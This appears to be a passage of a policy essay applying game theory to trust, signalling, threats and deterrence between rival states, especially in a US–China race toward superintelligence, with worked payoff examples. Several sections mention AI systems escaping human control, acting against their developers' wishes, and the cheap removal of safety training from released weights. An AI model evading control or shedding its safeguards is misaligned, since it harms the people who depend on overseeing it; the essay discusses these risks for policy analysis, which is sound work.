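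Pessimism seems to explain part of this disbelief. Yoder and Haynes looked at security-seeking players in conditions where holding back made sense. Those who competed anyway raised their trust by 0.19 on average after seeing a partner cooperate, while those who had held back raised theirs by 0.25. The players who competed also guessed their partner's type correctly 65 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for the others. Play did not change noticeably over a session, so inexperience with the game is an unlikely explanation. Yoder and Haynes conclude that offensive realism fails as an account of what rational states must do, but may describe how some people behave.

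Experiments with students playing for a dollar or two can test whether people follow the logic of the game when its rules hold exactly, but not whether those rules hold between governments. The players knew the true level of trust and the exact stakes, and they saw each other's moves without error. Governments rarely know any of this. But governments can talk, consult experts and deal with the same rival for decades, none of which the players could do.

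The size of the shortfall in the experiment is a poor guide to how often governments will fail. Yoder and Haynes acknowledge that experienced policymakers might act more rationally than students, and so come closer to the predictions. They cite a 2006 study by Mintz, Redd and Vedlitz in which military officers and students made significantly different choices. But officials also have more to fear, because L and G were equal in the experiment, at 33 cents each in the second round, while a government facing a rival's possible decisive advantage would have a much larger L. The finding that intermediate stakes work best is more likely to carry over to governments, because it appeared at every level of trust, most clearly when trust was high.

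### Why AI programmes are hard to read

Most of these difficulties are severe for governments trying to judge a rival's AI programme. The same model can help a company write software and help an army plan operations, so the technology may not reveal the programme's purpose. *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* (Kot, 2025) argues that rivals also consider whether the government of the country that owns the technology can direct private firms, and how closely its civilian and military industries work together. The stronger these ties, the harder it is to believe that a civilian project will stay civilian.

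Kot uses this to explain a change in American export controls. From the 1990s, the United States generally allowed China to buy dual-use goods for civilian purposes but refused sales that would directly and significantly strengthen its military. As the Chinese government drew firms and the armed forces closer together, American officials found it harder to tell civilian buyers from military ones. In October 2022 they restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to the whole country.

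The purpose of the new controls was also unclear. American officials said they were aimed at China's military, and Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen said in April 2023 that they were not meant to stifle China's economic modernisation. But controls meant to hold back the whole Chinese economy might have looked much the same, and some outside analysts thought this was their purpose. Kot warns that a single case cannot establish the theory, and that it may draw too sharp a contrast between American markets and Chinese state capitalism. The case does show how a government can stop trying to distinguish civilian from military uses even when the technology has not changed.

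Much of the progress in AI happens in software, which outsiders cannot easily see. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Security Dilemma*, Meserole (2018) pointed out that armed forces build AI into tanks, submarines and command centres they already have. A rival can count the submarines without learning how well their software works. Meserole suggested that public demonstrations, such as a Chinese navy test of more than 50 drones, could help. A demonstration reveals something about capability but little about intentions, and a government can keep its best systems out of view.

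These features make it harder to find a convincing costly signal. Closing a military AI laboratory would be unconvincing if the government could quickly adapt civilian models for the same work, because a greedy state would lose little by doing the same. Limiting the civilian models would be more convincing, but it would slow the economy and leave the country further behind if its rival cheated. Cuts in computing power would be easier to see than changes in software, but a government that gave up a tenth of its chips might make up the loss with better algorithms. Without inspectors inside the programme, its rival would not know whether it had given up any capability.

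## Signals that do little to expose the sender

Cutting an army is risky because the result depends heavily on whether the rival does the same. Releasing political prisoners is much less risky because its consequences are mostly domestic, and a hostile neighbour can do little to exploit them. The political scientist Roseanne McManus and her coauthors compare the two kinds of policy in *The Domestic Sources of International Trust*, a 2026 article in the *American Political Science Review*. According to Penn State's *McManus Publishes Article in APSR*, they argue that domestic policies are often more useful than arms cuts for building trust between rivals, because they can reveal a state's intentions abroad without exposing it to exploitation.

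### Independence

McManus and her coauthors call a choice independent if its payoff depends little on what the rival does. Independence, written β, runs from 0 for a choice like an arms cut to 1 for a choice whose payoff the rival cannot affect. Welfare reform is close to 1. Press freedom is somewhere in the middle, since a rival could use a newly free press to spread propaganda.

Their model is a two-round game like Kydd's, but the first-round choice can have any level of independence. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 1 to either type of state, and being exploited is worth −0.9. Exploiting a rival is worth −0.1 to a security-seeking state and 1.5 to a greedy one. The table gives the first-round payoffs for a state that is certain its rival will compete.

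| Independence, β | Security-seeking state cooperates | Security-seeking state competes | Greedy state cooperates | Greedy state competes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.9 | 0 | −0.9 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.24 | −0.06 | 0.24 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.1 | 1 | 1.5 |

When β is 0, neither type wants to cooperate. When β is 0.6, a security-seeking state does better by cooperating even though its rival will not, while a greedy state still does better by competing. The security-seeking state begins to prefer cooperation when β exceeds L/(L + G), which is 0.45 here because L is 0.9 and G is 1.1. A state needs the same level of trust to show restraint in a single encounter, so one that lacks the trust for an arms cut can instead look for a choice with enough independence.

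Above that level of independence, the first step can be as large as the state likes. A security-seeking state gains from the step itself, so a larger step benefits it more, while a greedy state has to give up more to imitate it. Suppose trust is 0.1 and β is 1. A greedy state that imitates loses 0.5 times the weight of the first round for a 10 per cent chance of gaining 1.5 later, so any first round at least 0.3 times as important as the second will deter it. In Kydd's game, a state with so little trust needed a first step between a fifth and a quarter as important as the second round. But when trust is high, a greedy state may still imitate, because it is more likely to meet a rival it can exploit later.

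### Why Kydd reached a different conclusion

When β is 0, McManus and her coauthors find that very low trust rules out cooperation, whereas Kydd holds that some small step is always available. The results differ mainly because the basic model used by McManus and her coauthors gives both rounds equal weight, so a frightened state cannot choose a smaller first step. With their illustrative payoffs, two states that trust each other equally need trust of at least 0.3 for the first round to reveal their types. McManus and her coauthors accept that a state could do better if it could choose the size of its first step, but note that a rival may not notice the removal of a few missiles, let alone judge what it means.

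The payoffs also differ. In Kydd's game, the best second-round outcome is worth the same to both types, but in the 2026 illustration it is worth 1.5 to a greedy state and only 1 to a security-seeking one. This larger prize can make Kydd's guarantee fail, as in the earlier example where exploitation was worth 5. When trust is below about 0.17, a first step of any size needs some independence to fully separate the types.

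### When domestic choices reveal foreign aims

A highly independent choice mainly shows what a government wants at home. It is evidence about foreign policy only if domestic and foreign aims are correlated. A government's choice of speed limit, for example, shows nothing about whether it would honour an arms treaty.

Suppose a rival's trust, meaning the probability it assigns to a government being security-seeking rather than greedy, is 0.2. If 80 per cent of security-seeking governments would adopt a certain reform but only 20 per cent of greedy ones would, seeing the reform should raise the rival's trust to 0.5. If the proportions were 60 and 40 per cent, trust should rise only to about 0.27. McManus and her coauthors find that a moderate correlation between a policy and a government's intentions can be enough to make cooperation possible, but which policies have that correlation depends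 on the observer. A larger public role for Islam in Turkey might worry European governments and reassure Islamist ones.

The main example is the Soviet Union under Mikhail Gorbachev, whose government released the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov from internal exile in 1986 and increased the number of exit visas for Soviet Jews from 1,000 to 80,000 between 1986 and 1988. American officials took these changes seriously before the two countries signed a treaty eliminating intermediate-range missiles in December 1987. But Gorbachev was also making concessions on arms during this period, so it is hard to say how much of the new trust came from his domestic reforms.

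The dissertation *Getting Your Message Across* offers a different explanation of why governments believe such signals. It argues that governments look for leaders who risk their own political position by giving up some control over domestic politics. Gorbachev's reforms fit this explanation too, but under it a reform that left the leader as secure as before would carry little weight.

### Moving first in South Korea

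Independence also allows one state to move first knowing that the other will not reciprocate immediately. This can happen when the first state has an independent choice, while the other has little trust and only risky choices. The first state's trust must be moderate. It learns nothing from the other's initial refusal, so it must already trust the other enough to cooperate later. But if it were very confident of later cooperation, a greedy state in its position would move first too.

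McManus and her coauthors illustrate this with South Korea after Park Chung-hee's military coup in May 1961. Park had once had Communist ties, and American intelligence could not rule out that he was still a Communist agent. Washington withheld recognition and support while his government suppressed Communists and began an authoritarian programme of economic reform. By October the American ambassador reported that the new regime offered much hope. President Kennedy received Park at the White House later that year, American aid continued, and South Korea eventually sent troops to Vietnam.

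The case is weak evidence about rivals. South Korea was a client state that wanted American money, so what it gained from these policies depended partly on Washington's response. Security-seeking here meant being anti-Communist, which is different from being unwilling to exploit a rival's restraint. A ruler who wanted aid and feared domestic opponents might have suppressed Communists whatever his long-term plans. The case does show that one government's repression can reassure another, and that waiting for the other side to move first need not prevent later cooperation.

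### Four candidate signals in AI

McManus and her coauthors suggest that domestic reforms might one day help the United States and China begin to build trust, but they do not apply the idea to AI. The comparison below is an inference from their model and from recent proposals.

| Signal | What a greedy state would lose | What the sender gives away | What the rival can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding domestic safety rules | Little, unless they limit military use | Speed, if they slow development | The published rules, but not secret exemptions |
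| Published test results and incidents | Some secrecy and surprise | Possibly methods for bringing out dangerous abilities | Only what the sender publishes |
| Shared safety research | Little, and it may benefit | Least for verification and shared protocols | The joint work, but not how the sender uses it |
| Repairs to widely used software | Ways into rivals' computer systems | Some access for its own spies | The repairs, but not flaws kept secret |

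Safety rules that prevent accidents and fraud benefit a country whatever its rival does. The benefit of rules that slow development depends more on the rival, which could pull ahead if it doesn't adopt them. Much of the existing safety work is voluntary. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, describe safety frameworks that leading Western developers have published and a set of commitments from a Chinese government think tank that 17 companies signed in 2024. Such promises are better evidence about the companies than about what either government would do with their technology.

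Binding rules on a government's own use of AI would be more informative. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) proposes several for the United States, including audits whenever officials remove a model's safeguards, tighter congressional oversight of secret weapons programmes, and a requirement that the president consult Congress before using force against another state. A leader who accepted such limits would give up some control, as *Getting Your Message Across* recommends. But the rules would need careful wording. An earlier war-powers bill might have missed a quick attack by autonomous weapons, because it covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. New rules for AI weapons could also alarm a rival by suggesting that such weapons were close.

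A greedy state that hoped to surprise its rival gives something up by publishing test results, but it can publish the reassuring ones and withhold the rest. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a rival could copy the techniques some tests use to get a model's best performance on dangerous tasks. Tests for false or biased content are much safer to share but less relevant to whether a country plans to attack.

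Reporting incidents can be useful even if it reveals little about intentions. Xiao, in *Beyond the AI Race*, points out that a rival might mistake an AI malfunction for a deliberate attack, and proposes exploring ways for the United States and China to communicate about incidents. A prompt report could help prevent retaliation over an accident if the rival believed it. The two governments would first need to agree on what counts as an incident. Bucknall and colleagues note that existing databases rely on news articles and so miss incidents that never become public.

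Shared safety research is a common proposal. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists it among ways to reduce racing between nations, along with demonstrations of AI systems behaving against their developers' wishes. *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* (Xiao, 2025) recommends starting with less sensitive subjects such as safety principles and best practices. American and Chinese researchers already work together on AI more than researchers from any other pair of countries, including on safety.

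Cooperating on safety research gives away more in some areas than in others. Bucknall and colleagues consider verification methods and shared protocols less risky than joint infrastructure or model testing. Safety research can also improve performance, as training models on human feedback did. A greedy state would therefore often be willing to take part. It would have more to lose from helping to develop verification methods if it expected inspectors to use them on its own programme, although it might try to hide a flaw that would let it cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the methods openly and paying outsiders to find such flaws.

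Sharing safety technology with a rival has a precedent. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. The early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets, and both countries benefited if neither had an accident. The gift was weak evidence of American intentions, because even an aggressive state would want to avoid an accidental nuclear war.

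Investment in defence is harder to interpret. If a country uses AI to find and repair flaws in software that its rival also runs, it loses some of its own ways to attack that rival. This loss would hurt a greedy state more than a security-seeking one, and the sender would still be safer from criminals. But a greedy state would give up nothing by protecting only its own networks, and could become more willing to attack because retaliation would do less damage. A rival can inspect repairs to public code, but it cannot tell how many other flaws the sender has found and kept for later.

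Xiao argues that talk of an AI race encourages policymakers to see even defensive or precautionary steps as offensive. An American safety standard would be especially easy to misread this way if it also made it harder for Chinese companies to sell their models in the United States.

### Dominance also requires safe AI

A state that wanted to dominate others with AI would need its systems to be reliable and obey orders. Similarly, developers and governments want models to follow their specifications, the documents that set out how developers want them to behave. Because they want this anyway, Patell and Guest think that spending research time on it may signal little unless the government also publicly commits to restraint.

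Suppose that 90 per cent of security-seeking states and 80 per cent of greedy ones would adopt a strong safety law. A rival that initially put the probability that a state was security-seeking at 0.3 should raise it only to about 0.33 after the state adopted the law. The law would therefore be poor evidence of peaceful aims, though it might still be worth having because it could prevent accidents that would hurt both countries. Better control over AI could even make a bid for dominance more attractive, because an aggressive government would fear its own systems less.

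The prospect of a decisive advantage makes the problem worse. Patell and Guest argue that an aggressive state on course for such an advantage would willingly accept any sacrifice that did not depend on its later conduct, because it would gain even more than a restrained state by avoiding a preventive attack. Independence does not remove this difficulty. In the earlier example with trust of 0.1, a fully independent first step had to be at least 0.3 times as important as the second round. If the greedy state's later prize were worth 15 instead of 1.5, the step would have to be three times as important as the second round. Few domestic AI policies could plausibly matter that much.

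A more informative measure would do a state little harm unless the state turned aggressive. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it has little control over, and use them remotely. If the United States broke a promise of restraint, the host could seize or destroy the chips. However, the United States would have to trust the host, and losing the chips might seem minor compared with what it could gain from a decisive advantage. It might also be able to take them back by force.

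They also propose writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications of American models, so that the models would refuse to help attack those countries. A greedy government would dislike this restriction much more than it would dislike a general safety rule. But developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably, and anyone with access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can cheaply undo common forms of safety training. The United States might therefore have to prove both that the original model would refuse and that nobody had altered it since.

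## Why threats need assurances, and assurances need threats

A government that has little hope of winning a rival's trust can still try to influence the rival with threats. But a threat works only if complying brings safety. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that "One more step and I shoot" deters only if it implies "And if you stop, I won't" (quoted in Glaser, Weiss and Christensen, *Taiwan and the True Sources of Deterrence*, 2023). An assurance also needs a threat, because a greedy state that receives only the assurance can take the step without fear.

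### The assurance dilemma

Threats and assurances are hard to make credible at the same time. The political scientist Reid Pauly describes an "assurance dilemma" in *When Do Threats Work?*, the introduction to his 2025 book *The Art of Coercion*. Whatever a state does to make its threat more credible, he argues, makes its promise not to punish less credible. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, trace the problem to power, because a stronger state can more easily carry out a threat but also break a promise. They think a reputation for restraint helps to offset this.

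The target of a threat has to compare two risks. Let x be the chance of punishment if it defies the threat, y the chance of punishment even if it complies, H the harm from punishment and c the cost of complying. It does better to comply when xH > c + yH, or

(x − y)H > c.

Suppose H is 50 and c is 20. If x is 0.8 and y is 0.1, the left side is 35 and the target complies. Now suppose the threatening state masses troops on the border. This raises x to 0.95, but it also raises y to 0.6, because the target now suspects an attack is coming anyway. The left side falls to 17.5, so the target defies the threat even though it finds it more credible than before. A harsher punishment can make up for this. If H were 80, the left side would be 28 and the target would comply, which fits Pauly's observation that targets accept a greater risk of betrayal to escape a worse fate.

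By different counts, American threats have succeeded between 18 and 31 per cent of the time. Pauly blames much of this low success rate on weak assurances. A target may fear that even if it complies, the punishment will continue because of some other demand, or that the coercing state's allies or legislators will punish it anyway. It may also fear that its concessions will expose misdeeds and invite new demands.

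Libya's leader, Muammar Qaddafi, had these fears in 2003, when the United States and Britain were pressing him to give up his nuclear programme. The invasion of Iraq that year made him more willing to explore a deal, but also made him suspect that the two governments meant to disarm him and then attack. By Pauly's account, he responded to the invasion and to Saddam Hussein's capture by asking for assurances. Washington and London kept officials who might wreck a deal out of the talks. They also showed Libya intelligence from the black-market network that had supplied it, so that Qaddafi could see that a confession would tell them little new, and he gave up the programme.

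Much of the evidence comes from American and British participants, who have reason to credit their own diplomacy, and nobody knows what happened to Libya's official archives. Iran also partly scaled back its nuclear weapons work in 2003, under a severe threat and without any assurances. In 2011, after the Libyan deal, American and British air power helped topple Qaddafi. Pauly recounts in *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the book's conclusion, that North Korean officials later cited Libya's fate as a reason to keep their own weapons.

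### Threats and assurances over Taiwan

China claims Taiwan and has not ruled out taking it by force. The United States arms the island but, under a policy called strategic ambiguity, does not specify when it would fight for it. Glaser and colleagues want stronger defences for Taiwan and clearer assurances to go with them. (Bonnie Glaser, a China specialist, is not the Charles Glaser who wrote *Fear Factor*.)

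They use "assurance" to mean a guarantee that whether a threat is carried out depends entirely on what its target does. A state can give an assurance without waiting for anything in return, because it is not a reward. They want Washington to say that it does not support Taiwanese independence and will accept any settlement that both sides reach peacefully and the people of Taiwan agree to. They also want American officials to stop implying that the island is too strategically valuable to let go, because that would give Beijing no reason to wait. Taiwan's ruling party could suspend the clause in its 1991 charter calling for a Republic of Taiwan, and restore it later if necessary.

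They think China should offer assurances too. It could again keep its military exercises on its own side of the Taiwan Strait's centre line. Instead, it has offered fewer assurances over time. In 1993 it promised not to station troops on Taiwan after unification, but its 2022 policy paper omitted that promise.

In *This Is What America Is Getting Wrong About China and Taiwan* (2023), Oriana Skylar Mastro explains the danger of relying on strength alone. The United States might be able to deter China's leader, Xi Jinping, from a war he merely wanted. But if he thought that restraint meant losing Taiwan for good, he might see war as necessary, and the United States might not be able to achieve the dominance needed to stop him. In the inequality above, c would then be very large.

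Kuo, Hunzeker and Christopher agree in *Scared Strait* (2024) that deterrence requires both threats and assurances, but deny that China and Taiwan are in a security dilemma. They think Xi clearly aims to control Taiwan, and expect concessions to encourage him. They may be right about Xi, but even a greedy state compares attacking with waiting, and it is harder to deter if waiting looks hopeless. Their warning applies better to concessions that would weaken Taiwan's defences, which Glaser and colleagues do not recommend.

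Assurances can still do harm if they sound timid. In *Balancing Acts*, a Foreign Policy Research Institute roundtable by Beckley, Gvosdev and colleagues, Takuya Matsuda points out that coercion short of war thrives when the other side is openly reluctant to escalate. The American assurance also depends on Beijing's belief that the people of Taiwan might someday consent to unification, which Washington does not control. If Beijing decides they never will, it gains little from a promise to respect their consent. The debate continues in a Brookings collection by Hass, Blanchette and colleagues (2026), which includes Glaser's essay on diplomacy and Matthew Turpin's case for "greater clarity and less ambiguity".

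### Conditional restraint

A state can also attach a threat to its own restraint. Under conditional restraint, it holds back as long as its rival does, keeps the means to resume competing, and says in advance what would make it resume. In 1962, the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a similar policy, in which a state would announce small concessions, carry them out and invite its rival to match them, while keeping its ability to retaliate. Pauly's *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula* mentions this proposal as a forerunner of later work on reassurance.

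The payoffs from Kydd's game show why the speed of the response matters. Suppose two states agree to hold back for a year. Each month, a state gets 2 for mutual restraint, 1 for exploiting its rival, 0 for mutual competition and −1 for being exploited. For a greedy state, the 2 and the 1 are swapped. If one side cheats, the other needs some months to notice and resume competing, and both compete from then on.

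A greedy rival does best by behaving at first and cheating once it is too late for anyone to respond. If a response takes three months, the rival cheats for the last three. The security-seeking state gets 18 from the first nine months and loses 3 in the rest, for a total of 15. It would have got only 3 by competing from the start, so it should hold back even if it knows that its rival is greedy.

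| Months before a response | Holding back conditionally, against a greedy rival | Competing from the start, against a greedy rival | Trust needed to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15 | 3 | None |
| 8 | 0 | 4 | 0.2 |
| 12 | −12 | 0 | 0.5 |

When a response takes the whole year, it comes too late to help, and the state needs as much trust as it would in a single encounter.

The terms also help distinguish between rivals, because only a greedy one wants to break them. A security-seeking rival gets 24 by keeping them all year and would lose by cheating in any month. A greedy one gets 12 by keeping them and 15 by cheating for the last three months, so it eventually exposes itself, and its victim's loss is limited. If the arrangement has no known end, the prospect of a quick response may make even a greedy state keep to the terms indefinitely. Its good behaviour would then reveal little about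 its aims, but its rival would have less need to know them. Keeping the means to compete can also make good behaviour more informative, because a greedy state then has less to gain later by pretending now. Yoder gives the same reason for favouring limited containment.

Conditional restraint protects a state much less if a decisive advantage is within reach, because a victim of cheating in the last three months could then lose far more than 3.

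Detection errors can wreck the policy even between two security-seeking states. Suppose that each month, each state has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that the other has cheated. They then have only about a 29 per cent chance of getting through the year without a false alarm. If the monthly chance of error is 1 per cent, that rises to about 79 per cent. A state could wait for a second warning before resuming, but that would give a real cheat more time. It could instead respond to the first warning with a brief, limited resumption, so that one mistake did not end the arrangement. Closer monitoring would reduce both false alarms and missed cheating, but it would cost money and require the states to give up some secrecy.

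### Threatening to disrupt a rival's AI project

Under conditional restraint, a state threatens its rival only with renewed competition. In 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang proposed a stronger threat, which they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They expect that a state with sole control of superintelligence, AI that surpasses humans in nearly every domain, could dominate all the others. Rivals would therefore threaten to disrupt any state's attempt to gain such control, and would carry out the threat if necessary. If every government expects this, none has much to gain from racing for dominance.

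The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers deter an attack by being able to retaliate. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) stress that MAIM works differently, because a state acts before its rival has the weapon. Their main example of a red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research and development without human involvement. They want governments to discuss where the lines are, start with mild measures, avoid shielding their own projects so heavily that others panic, and work towards inspections. They hope this would hold off the danger for some years, until states could agree on something easier to verify.

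The threat requires each government to see when the other is approaching the line, and to distinguish a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial one. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that governments can do either reliably. They can watch chips, computing power and data centres, he argues, but better algorithms may matter just as much. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials in January 2025 with R1, a model it had developed at low cost. Progress may also come in many laboratories at once, and in bursts too short for a government to confirm what it has seen. Spies sent to monitor a project could steal its methods, which would increase tension.

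Arnold's examples include a false alarm, in which a country stockpiling chips for a national cloud service appears to be racing for superintelligence, and a missed violation, in which foreign intelligence fails to notice a new model design. Both kinds of mistake weaken the threat. Missed violations lower x, the chance of disruption for a state that crosses the line, and false alarms raise y, the chance for one that does not. If observers caught 60 per cent of violations but also mistook 30 per cent of innocent programmes for violations, the difference between x and y would be 0.3, below the 0.4 it had to exceed in the earlier example, with H at 50 and c at 20.

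In *Refining MAIM* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favours halting the development of advanced AI, argues that the MAIM proposal is circular. The proposal relies on the threat of disruption to win inspections, but a government may need inspections before it can tell when to carry out the threat. MIRI also notes that AI takes over research gradually, so no single step clearly crosses the line. Disruption might only delay a project. In war games MIRI describes, the United States and China disrupted each other's projects and both carried on more slowly. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that if developers learned to withstand lesser measures, deterrence would rest on the threat of military attack alone. MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at advanced chip production or large concentrations of computing power. Outsiders could see these more easily,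 but the world would have to wait longer for some of AI's benefits.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They say most projections put months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence, which would leave time to act. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, contrasts MAIM with nuclear deterrence, where an attack is an obvious red line. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that vague red lines can also deter. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has tested the threshold. Even a state determined to race would have to spend time and money protecting its project.

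The reply about visibility is only partly convincing. A race would produce false alarms anyway, but officials who had already adopted a policy of disruption would be more likely to act on them. The time available to respond depends on forecasts that may be wrong, and some of it passes before outsiders notice anything. Vague lines work best when a rival has no ordinary reason to go near them. No government needs to come close to destroying another's power grid, but any laboratory that automates more of its research moves closer to a recursion.

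### Attacking on suspicion

Before anyone proposed MAIM, Debs and Monteiro (2014) studied the danger of hidden projects in *Known Unknowns*. In their model, a state can invest in arms and a rival can attack to stop it. If the rival can see every investment, peace holds, because the threat of preventive war deters any investment that would shift power greatly and quickly. If the state can hide its investments, it may be tempted to finish arming before the rival can stop it. The rival knows this, so it may attack without conclusive evidence that the state is arming.

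How much suspicion is enough to make an attack worthwhile depends on the stakes. Suppose an attack would bring the attacker a loss of 20 but would certainly stop a rival's secret project that would otherwise bring the attacker a loss of 100. Attacking is worthwhile if the chance that the project exists is above 20 per cent. If the project would give the rival a decisive advantage, and so bring a loss of 1,000, any chance above 2 per cent is enough. The risk of nuclear war should make the United States and China much more cautious. If it raised the expected loss from an attack to 500, the chance that the decisive project exists would have to be above 50 per cent.

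States can therefore attack a rival over a project it does not have. Iraq destroyed its programmes for weapons of mass destruction after the 1991 Gulf War but never fully disclosed them. According to Pauly, Saddam Hussein admitted only what he thought his enemies already knew, and stopped making concessions once he concluded that nothing he did would end the sanctions. The United States and its allies invaded in 2003 and found no active programme.

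MAIM could reassure a security-seeking state that feared a rival's attempt at dominance and could prove that it was not making one itself. Such a state would lose little by holding back, and the mutual threat would protect it too. But the state making the threat would also have to hold back. If Washington threatened Chinese projects while American companies pressed ahead, Beijing would probably see an attempt at dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves write that an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully would not reassure Russia. Russia would have little more reason to believe a promise to disrupt only dangerous projects.

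Hendrycks and Khoja also say that if a rival protected its project heavily and shrugged off negotiations and milder measures, others would have ample confirmation of its "belligerent intentions". Yet a frightened state would also protect its project if others had threatened to disable it. Suppose that 90 per cent of greedy states and 70 per cent of security-seeking ones would protect their projects in this situation. A government that began with trust of 0.5 should then lower it only to about 0.44. A refusal to admit inspectors would be stronger evidence, unless the state feared, as Saddam did, that its enemies would use what the inspectors learned.

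## What changes when the race itself is dangerous to both sides

A threat depends on a rival's willingness to carry it out, but a state that lost control of its own AI would suffer whether or not anyone wanted to punish it. Loss of control means people can no longer constrain an AI system, even when it acts in ways they did not intend. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) treat this as a new danger of racing, alongside the familiar dangers of defeat and war. If winning may destroy the winner, even a state that wants dominance may prefer that neither side race, so its rival has less need to find out what it wants.

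### How dangerous winning has to be

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) work out how large the danger must be for this to happen. In their model, two states compete to build superintelligence, and each either races or pauses. A state that pauses takes every precaution, which slows it down but removes the danger. A state that races is faster, but if it wins, it loses control of its AI with probability r.

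A state gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if its rival does, where W is the winner's advantage and runs from 0 to 1. If either side loses control, both get −C. Let p be a state's chance of winning when both pause, and p′ its chance when it races alone. Against a rival that pauses, pausing is at least as good as racing when

p + (1 − p)(1 − W) ≥ p′(1 − r − rC) + (1 − p′)(1 − W),

which simplifies to

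r(1 + C) ≥ W(1 − p/p′).

The left side is the expected harm from losing control, for a side that raced and won. On the right, 1 − p/p′ is the share of its wins that are due to racing, and W is the value of each of those wins.

Racing helps more when technological uncertainty, σ, is low, because a small gain in speed then usually decides the winner. In the model, p′ = p/(p + (1 − p)e^(−r/σ)).

Suppose the two states are evenly matched, so p is 0.5, and the winner takes everything, so W is 1. Let r be 0.15 and σ be 0.1. Racing alone then raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to about 82 per cent. The right side of the condition is about 0.39, so C has to be at least 1.59. Each state therefore prefers a mutual pause if losing control would be at least about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good.

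This assumes that the rival pauses. If the rival races, pausing alone makes sense only when C is at least 8.86. Between those values, each state wants to pause if it expects the other to, so the earlier formula for trust, t ≥ L/(L + G), applies again.

| C | Both pause | It races alone | It pauses alone | Both race | Trust needed to pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 | No amount is enough |
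| 2 | 0.50 | 0.45 | −0.06 | 0.13 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.43 | −0.33 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 | None |

When C is 1, the state is greedy, because it would rather exploit a rival's pause than join it. When C is 2 or more, it counts as security-seeking in this race, although it values victory as much as before. Its rival can trust it to want a mutual pause without believing its ambitions are modest.

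An uneven race can be harder to stop. If the leader has an 88 per cent chance of winning when both pause, it prefers a mutual pause however small C is. The laggard could raise its chance from 12 to 38 per cent by racing, so it prefers a mutual pause only if C is at least 3.6.

A smaller prize makes a pause easier. In the evenly matched example, lowering W from 1 to 0.7 reduces the required C from 1.59 to about 0.81. A believable promise to treat the loser well could therefore make a rival more willing to pause, even if it had doubts about the danger.

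In the model, a pause removes all of the danger and the game ends as soon as somebody wins, and both assumptions favour pausing. The value of 0.15 for r is a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers. Roussel and colleagues think there is currently limited room for a moratorium that serves each state's own interests, but that this room is growing as alarm about AI spreads. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which called in 2025 for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely.

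### A race that neither side wants

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions used to justify a race to superintelligence also make the race dangerous. Someone who wants the United States to race has to believe that superintelligence would overpower any army, including a nuclear-armed one. A rival with the same belief would have a reason to attack before the project was finished. To give one country such an advantage, the technology would also have to improve very quickly, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it. Losing control of such a system would be a disaster for the country that built it. Even if control succeeded, the few people in charge of the system would have overwhelming power over their own country, and American democracy might not survive.

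They conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each would hold back if it expected the other to. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each does better by racing whatever the other does. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for holding back alone. The gain from mutual restraint over racing alone (G) is then 8, and the loss from holding back alone rather than racing too (L) is 1, so a state does better by holding back if it sees more than about an 11% chance that the other will. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), a shorter version of the argument, adds that the worse a race would be, the less reliable verification has to be for states to accept it.

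A shared danger does not stop a race by itself, as another of their examples shows. Suppose the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build it, which would lead to either loss of control or Chinese dominance. It considers those two outcomes equally bad, so it will build. If an agreement cut the 20 per cent chance to 5, the United States would hold back.

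*Against racing to AGI*, by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, starts from a prisoner's dilemma and changes the payoffs in two steps.

| | Case for racing | With the risks of a race | With doubts about the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing alone | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Holding back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One risk of racing is that it leaves less time for safety research. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next one replaces it. The benefit of winning is also in doubt, because a small lead might not be enough for dominance, and a burst of progress fast enough to produce a large lead would make the winner more likely to lose control of its AI.

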